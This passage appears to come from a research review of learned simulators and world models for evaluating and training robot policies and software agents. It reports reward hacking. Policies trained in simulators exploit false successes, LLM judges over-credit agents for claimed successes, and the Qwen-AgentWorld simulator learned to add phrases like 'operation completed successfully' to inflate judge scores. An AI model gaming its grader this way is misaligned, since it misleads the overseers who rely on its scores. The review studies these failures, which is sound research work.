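Wang, Syed and colleagues tested four types of policy at several stages of training. They ran each policy from 20 starting arrangements, both in their simulator and on the real robot. The two sets of scores had a strong positive correlation in all four tasks. In three tasks, policies tended to score slightly higher in the simulator, which matters little if the scores are used only to compare policies. All the starting arrangements were within the range covered by the simulator's training data.

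GeniWorld's scores also correlated positively with real success, including in scenes with added clutter, where an earlier model called Ctrl-World badly distorted the objects the robot was handling. A simulator can therefore remain useful for ranking policies in scenes somewhat different from its training data.

Realistic images alone are not enough, as Zhang also found. Wang, Gao and Shen tested whether several navigation models could identify which of three sequences of movements had actually led to a goal. NWM, which generates images, was right about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Their own model generates no images, and without being shown the goal in advance it was right 58% to 91% of the time, depending on the dataset. It had an advantage, however, because they had trained it specifically to compare movements.

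### Why optimisation can break the ranking

A simulator can make many mistakes and still rank policies correctly, provided it makes them equally often for every policy. Let s be a policy's real success rate, f the share of real failures that the simulator counts as successes, and m the share of real successes that it counts as failures. The policy's score in the simulator is

(1 − m)s + f(1 − s) = f + (1 − f − m)s.

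If f and m are the same for all policies and add up to less than 1, the score always rises with s. With f = 0.2 and m = 0.1, policies with true success rates of 40%, 60% and 80% score 48%, 62% and 76%. These scores rank the policies correctly and correlate perfectly with the true success rates, even though the simulator gets at least one outcome in ten wrong.

Reinforcement learning inside the simulator can raise f, the share of failures that the simulator counts as successes. Training rewards imagined success even when it isn't real, so it favours failures that the simulator counts as successes. Suppose a policy trained this way still succeeds only 40% of the time, but the simulator now counts 80% of its failures as successes. Its score is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 84%, which is higher than the score of the policy that really succeeds 80% of the time. This is a practical example of the inverted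 ranking in the theory of model exploitation.

The correlations found so far don't rule this out, because both studies measured them on policies trained to copy real demonstrations, not to score well in the simulator. To validate a simulator for reinforcement learning, the comparison would have to include policies trained inside it, at several stages of training.

Tang and colleagues found something similar with a network that estimates how much of a task is complete. Using its estimates to choose starting points for imagined rollouts, beginning with states near the end of the task, improved learning. But when they used the same estimates as the reward, the policy did poorly. They think the network, which had learned only from expert demonstrations, was unreliable in the unusual states that the policy explored. Rough estimates were good enough for choosing starting points because the policy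 was not rewarded for making them wrong.

RISE trains on a related estimate and gets much better results. Its value model also learned from failed attempts, and its rollouts stay close to recorded states, so the policy probably had fewer opportunities to exploit the value model. World-VLA-Loop feeds new rollouts back into the model, which also guards against exploitation because the false successes then appear in the data as failures.

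### Searching for failures

In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a world model to search for rare but serious failures that an average score can hide. They fit the model to the log of an agent's training, including the agent's actions, so that it can predict both what the agent would do and how the environment would respond. Given a new configuration, such as a road layout or a starting position, the model generates several imagined episodes without running the agent or the original simulator.

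At each imagined step, the model predicts whether the episode ends and whether that ending would be a failure. The score for the configuration is the average over episodes of

Σ (chance that the episode ends at step t) × (chance of failure if it ends there).

Suppose an imagined car has a 20% chance of stopping at the first step, and a stop there has a 90% chance of being a crash. Otherwise the car stops at the second step, where the chance of a crash is 10%. The score is the total chance of a crash, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. A search algorithm looks for high-scoring configurations, and the tester then runs the agent on the most promising ones.

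Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest on a parking agent, a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright, and a self-driving car. Each method proposed 50 configurations, and only failures missing from the training log counted. The table compares the best version of DreamTest with the best competing method that learns to predict failures. The last column shows the average number of failures in 50 recorded configurations chosen at random.

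| Agent | DreamTest | Best competing method | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.7 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 3.3 |
| Self-driving car | 12.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 |

The advantage over the competing method was statistically significant for parking and driving, but not for the humanoid. The competing methods predict failure directly from the configuration. Imagining the episode probably helps because a failure depends on a sequence of events, such as a car leaving one bend and entering the next too fast.

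DreamTest also predicted failures outside the range of its training data, but better for some kinds of change than for others. Xu and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of configurations and equals the failure rate for a random one. When the car started from positions beyond the recorded range, DreamTest scored 0.203 and the best competitor 0.083. When the goal was a parking slot that never appeared in the log, they scored 0.067 and 0.058, and the difference was not statistically significant.

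All these agents ran in conventional simulators, so the experiment doesn't show that DreamTest can predict the failures of a real robot. Like WAKER, DreamTest searches only the settings that someone has allowed to vary.

Predictions about failure can also go out of date as the agent changes. When Xu and colleagues reran configurations from the training logs with the final agents, the outcome changed for 2% of the parking configurations, 8% of the humanoid ones and 10% of the driving ones. The final humanoid agent passed 439 configurations logged as failures but failed 406 logged as passes. After further training in imagination, a tester would therefore need to run the new policy, both to update the failure predictor and to check the configurations that the old policy had passed.

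## Software agents trained in environments simulated by language models

Software agents click links, type commands or call tools, and the environment usually replies in text, so a language model can simulate the environment by writing the replies. Agents trained in such simulations have become better at using real websites, search engines and tools, and in one comparison simulated practice worked better than practice with a live search engine. But a language model already knows a lot about software from its general training, so these results are only weak evidence about what an agent can learn from limited recordings.

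### How the simulation works

When an agent types a command, such as one to display the file report.txt, the simulator receives the command, a description of the computer and the exchange so far, and predicts what the screen would show. The agent reads this text and chooses its next command. When the agent finishes or runs out of turns, a program or a language model checks whether it completed the task. The agent then learns from the result, often with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task.

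These rollouts usually cover a whole task, so an early mistake by the simulator can affect everything after it. *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the simulator describe only what changes on a web page, so it has less to predict, and mixes real expert trajectories into the agent's training.

### Qwen-AgentWorld

Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, describe the broadest of these simulators, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained on more than 10 million recorded trajectories. The recordings cover seven domains: tool calls, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsing and desktop computers. Text descriptions replace the screen images in the last three. Training has three stages:

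1. In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict recorded responses. It also trains on texts about fields such as law, medicine and finance, because simulating a hospital's computer system requires some medical knowledge.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, 7,094 examples teach the model to reason about an action's effects before it predicts the response.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model predicts one response from each of about 92,000 trajectories. A language model's scores provide 90% of the reward, and programs that check for exact correctness provide the rest.

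To measure fidelity, the team collected 2,170 real responses from sources kept out of training. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real response and scored its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. On a scale from 0 to 100, the larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld averaged 58.7, compared with 54.7 for the model it started from and 58.3 for GPT-5.4. Web search was the hardest domain, with a top score of 37.8. Every prediction followed a real history, so the benchmark doesn't measure how errors build up when the simulator continues from its own output.

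### Simulated practice against real practice

The claim that simulation beat real training rests on WideSearch, a benchmark of 200 tasks in which an agent collects facts from the web into a table. The score, item-level F1, combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of required entries it found. A 35-billion-parameter agent scored 34.0 before training, 50.3 after training in simulation, and 45.6 after training with a live search engine. The comparison covers only the first 60 training steps, so training with the live engine might have caught up later.

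The simulated searches took place in 1,000 fictional worlds, each built around a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, such as a smartphone market ranking for 2029. Because the facts were invented, the agent couldn't answer from memory, and it never used a real search engine during this training. Its improvement on real searches is good evidence that search skills can transfer to new content. However, the simulator had trained on recordings of real searches, so web search wasn't a new domain for the simulator.

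The two kinds of practice also differed in difficulty. Zuo and colleagues prompted the simulator to give only partial answers in its search results, so the agent had to open the pages. During training, the agent using the simulator went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while the agent using the live search engine dropped to 1.5. Much of the advantage may come from this harder practice, which could be tested by shortening a real search engine's results in the same way.

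In a separate experiment, Zuo and colleagues trained the agent in 4,000 simulated environments of OpenClaw, a platform for everyday digital work that was absent from the simulator's training data. They then tested the agent on two benchmarks.

| Simulator used for practice | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, a general language model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
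| Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

This is the closest the study comes to a held-out environment, and the specialised simulator clearly helped. But the team built the simulated environments from a small set of real OpenClaw recordings, and the tasks involve files, code and web browsers, all of which the simulator had been exposed to elsewhere. The study doesn't include an agent trained in the real OpenClaw, so it can't show whether real or simulated training would have worked better there.

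For tool use, simulated practice helped much more when the simulator had detailed instructions for each environment. On MCPMark, a benchmark of 127 multi-step tasks, practice without these instructions raised the agent's success rate from 21.5% to 24.6%, while practice with them raised it to 33.8%. On another benchmark, Tool Decathlon, the score fell from 32.4 to 31.5 without the instructions and rose to 36.1 with them. The instructions described hidden details, such as database contents and permissions, taken from successful real trajectories. They also specified when the simulator should produce errors or withhold results, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra information from that of the deliberate difficulties.

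Learning to predict the environment also helped without any simulated practice. Training an agent only to predict single responses raised its WideSearch score from 33.4 to 46.2, which is most of the improvement that the similar agent got from practising in the fictional worlds. In Minecraft, learning the world model also improved the Dreamer 4 agent before it practised in imagination.

### DreamGym

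DreamGym, a smaller system, allows a more direct comparison of real and simulated training because its agents trained in both versions of the same environments. To build its simulator, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025, *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model to reason about each action and then predict the next state and reward. The simulator looks up similar past experiences before each prediction. It also generates new variations of tasks that the agent completes only some of the time, since the agent has most to learn from those.

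The table gives average success rates for three agent models. WebShop is an online shop, ALFWorld is a set of household tasks described in text, and WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on realistic websites. All the agents except those in the first row used GRPO.

| Training | Real steps used by the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded behaviour | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
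| Practice in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| Practice in DreamGym | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| DreamGym, then the real environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

In WebShop, practice in DreamGym alone nearly matched real practice. In ALFWorld, it was slightly worse than training by imitation. On WebArena-Lite, it did better than real practice, but the real practice had serious problems. Chen and colleagues could run only four sessions at a time, and the environment sometimes scored tasks incorrectly. They also report DreamGym's success rate on WebArena-Lite inconsistently, as above 30% in the text but 9.1% to 14.5% in the results table.

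The zero in the table counts only the agent's own steps. The simulator had trained on 3,600 to 5,200 real trajectories for each environment. At about ten steps each, that is roughly 36,000 to 52,000 steps, or about half the number used by the agents with real practice.

Chen and colleagues also tested agents in environments other than those they had trained in. Agents trained on simulated WebShop tasks did better in WebArena than agents trained in WebArena itself by imitation, and the same was true in the other direction. Performance dropped sharply when agents moved from either web environment to ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks.

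### Prior knowledge in place of recordings

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models predict an environment's next response when they have little or no data from that environment. The table gives the share of responses that each model predicted exactly. SciWorld is a set of simulated science tasks, and TextWorld is a set of text adventure games.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on recordings |
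|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |

General knowledge helps a simulator considerably, but fine-tuning on 40,000 to 70,000 recorded trajectories made a much smaller model far more accurate. DreamGym's results suggest that prior knowledge can replace some recordings. With little data, a simulator built on a model already specialised for the web produced better WebArena agents than one built on a general model, but the general one caught up as the data grew.

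Success with a simulator like Qwen-AgentWorld doesn't show that a small or narrow set of recordings is enough. If no recording shows a certain terminal command, the language model has probably still seen the command in manuals and forum posts. A Dreamer agent's world model learns from scratch, so it has no such source. Something missing from the simulator's training trajectories is therefore much less likely to be new to a language model than to a world model trained only on recordings.

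A language model's prior knowledge can also be wrong about a new variation. Suppose a company's internal tool has a "delete" command that moves a file to an archive. A language model without recordings of that tool will probably predict that the file is gone, and the agent will never learn to look in the archive. A fair test of limited coverage would use software with unfamiliar rules and vary how many recordings reveal them. The fictional search worlds had unfamiliar facts, but search worked as usual.

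Even with a language model's prior knowledge, a simulator still needs recordings of varied behaviour, which also mattered in the earlier coverage experiments. Li and colleagues trained one SciWorld simulator on 4,000 trajectories from GPT-4o and another on 1,000 from each of four agents. They then had a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, act in each simulator and replayed its actions in the real environment. Actions from the simulator trained only on GPT-4o's trajectories succeeded 49% as often as the agent did when it acted directly in the real environment. For the simulator trained on four agents' trajectories, the figure was 81%.

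### Invented contents

A language model simulating a search engine can't look up real results, so it often invents them. In the same kind of replay test, actions that agents chose in simulated WebShop succeeded in the real shop only 67% as often, on average, as the agents' direct attempts there. The figure was 96% in ALFWorld, where the rules are simple and the simulator received a full description of the starting state. When Li and colleagues started the WebShop simulation from real search results, the figure for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%, so the simulator had learned how the shop worked but lacked information about its products.

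*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates only part of the environment, which avoids some invented results. Its bug-fixing agent reads and edits code with real file operations, while language models predict the results of running the code or its tests. Training on trajectories from this environment raised the agent's success on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 52.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 55.0%. But the simulator also received the correct fix for each bug, which the agent couldn't see. That information wouldn't be available for a bug that nobody has solved.

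### Lost and incorrect state

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why rereading the conversation isn't always enough for a simulator to track the state of its environment. For example, deleting report.txt may produce no visible output, but a later attempt to open the file should fail. The simulator has to work out the hidden change when it happens and remember it. The paper's system keeps an explicit record of the current state and checks each proposed change before saving it. Actions that agents took in this simulator worked more often in the real environment than actions from a simulator that relied on an ordinary prompt.

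Language models can fail to predict the effect of even a single tool call. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models the full current state and the code of the tool being called. When the call changed nothing, the models were right at least 99% of the time. When it changed something, they predicted the whole new state correctly in only 10% to 23% of cases. When it made five or more changes, the best model was right in 12% of cases.

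The agent may not see these errors. When a call made three or more changes and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right visible reply in 50% to 64% of cases. A simulated shop might correctly reply that an order has been cancelled but fail to return the item to stock, and the mistake would matter only when the agent tried to buy the item again. The test is somewhat harsh, because some required values, such as timestamps, were impossible to predict, and the main results come from models that answered without extended reasoning.

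*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a related problem called hallucination drift, in which an agent explores states that the simulator never trained on and the simulator's replies stop resembling any real environment. One remedy is to store the environment's state in an ordinary database and have a program update it, so that the language model doesn't have to track the changes.

### Lenient judgements of success

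A simulator can also report success when the agent has failed. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed 100% of its tasks in one simulator, but the same actions completed only 69% when Li and colleagues replayed them in the real game. The agent completed 97% when it played the real game directly, so the tasks were not too hard for it. Either the simulator accepted actions that the game would have rejected, or it marked tasks as complete too early.

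The risk is greater when a language model decides the reward. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), prompted models simulate the tools and the user and also grade the agent. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that such judges can credit an agent for describing a success that never happened. This is a form of model exploitation in which the errors are in the judge. A false pass does more harm than a false fail because it can lead training to select a bad policy.

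Zuo and colleagues saw a similar problem while training Qwen-AgentWorld itself. The simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's score without making the prediction more accurate. They countered this partly with the programs that check for exact correctness. A larger judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a judge with 235 billion parameters gave high scores to predictions from a 7-billion-parameter model that showed no real understanding of the environment.
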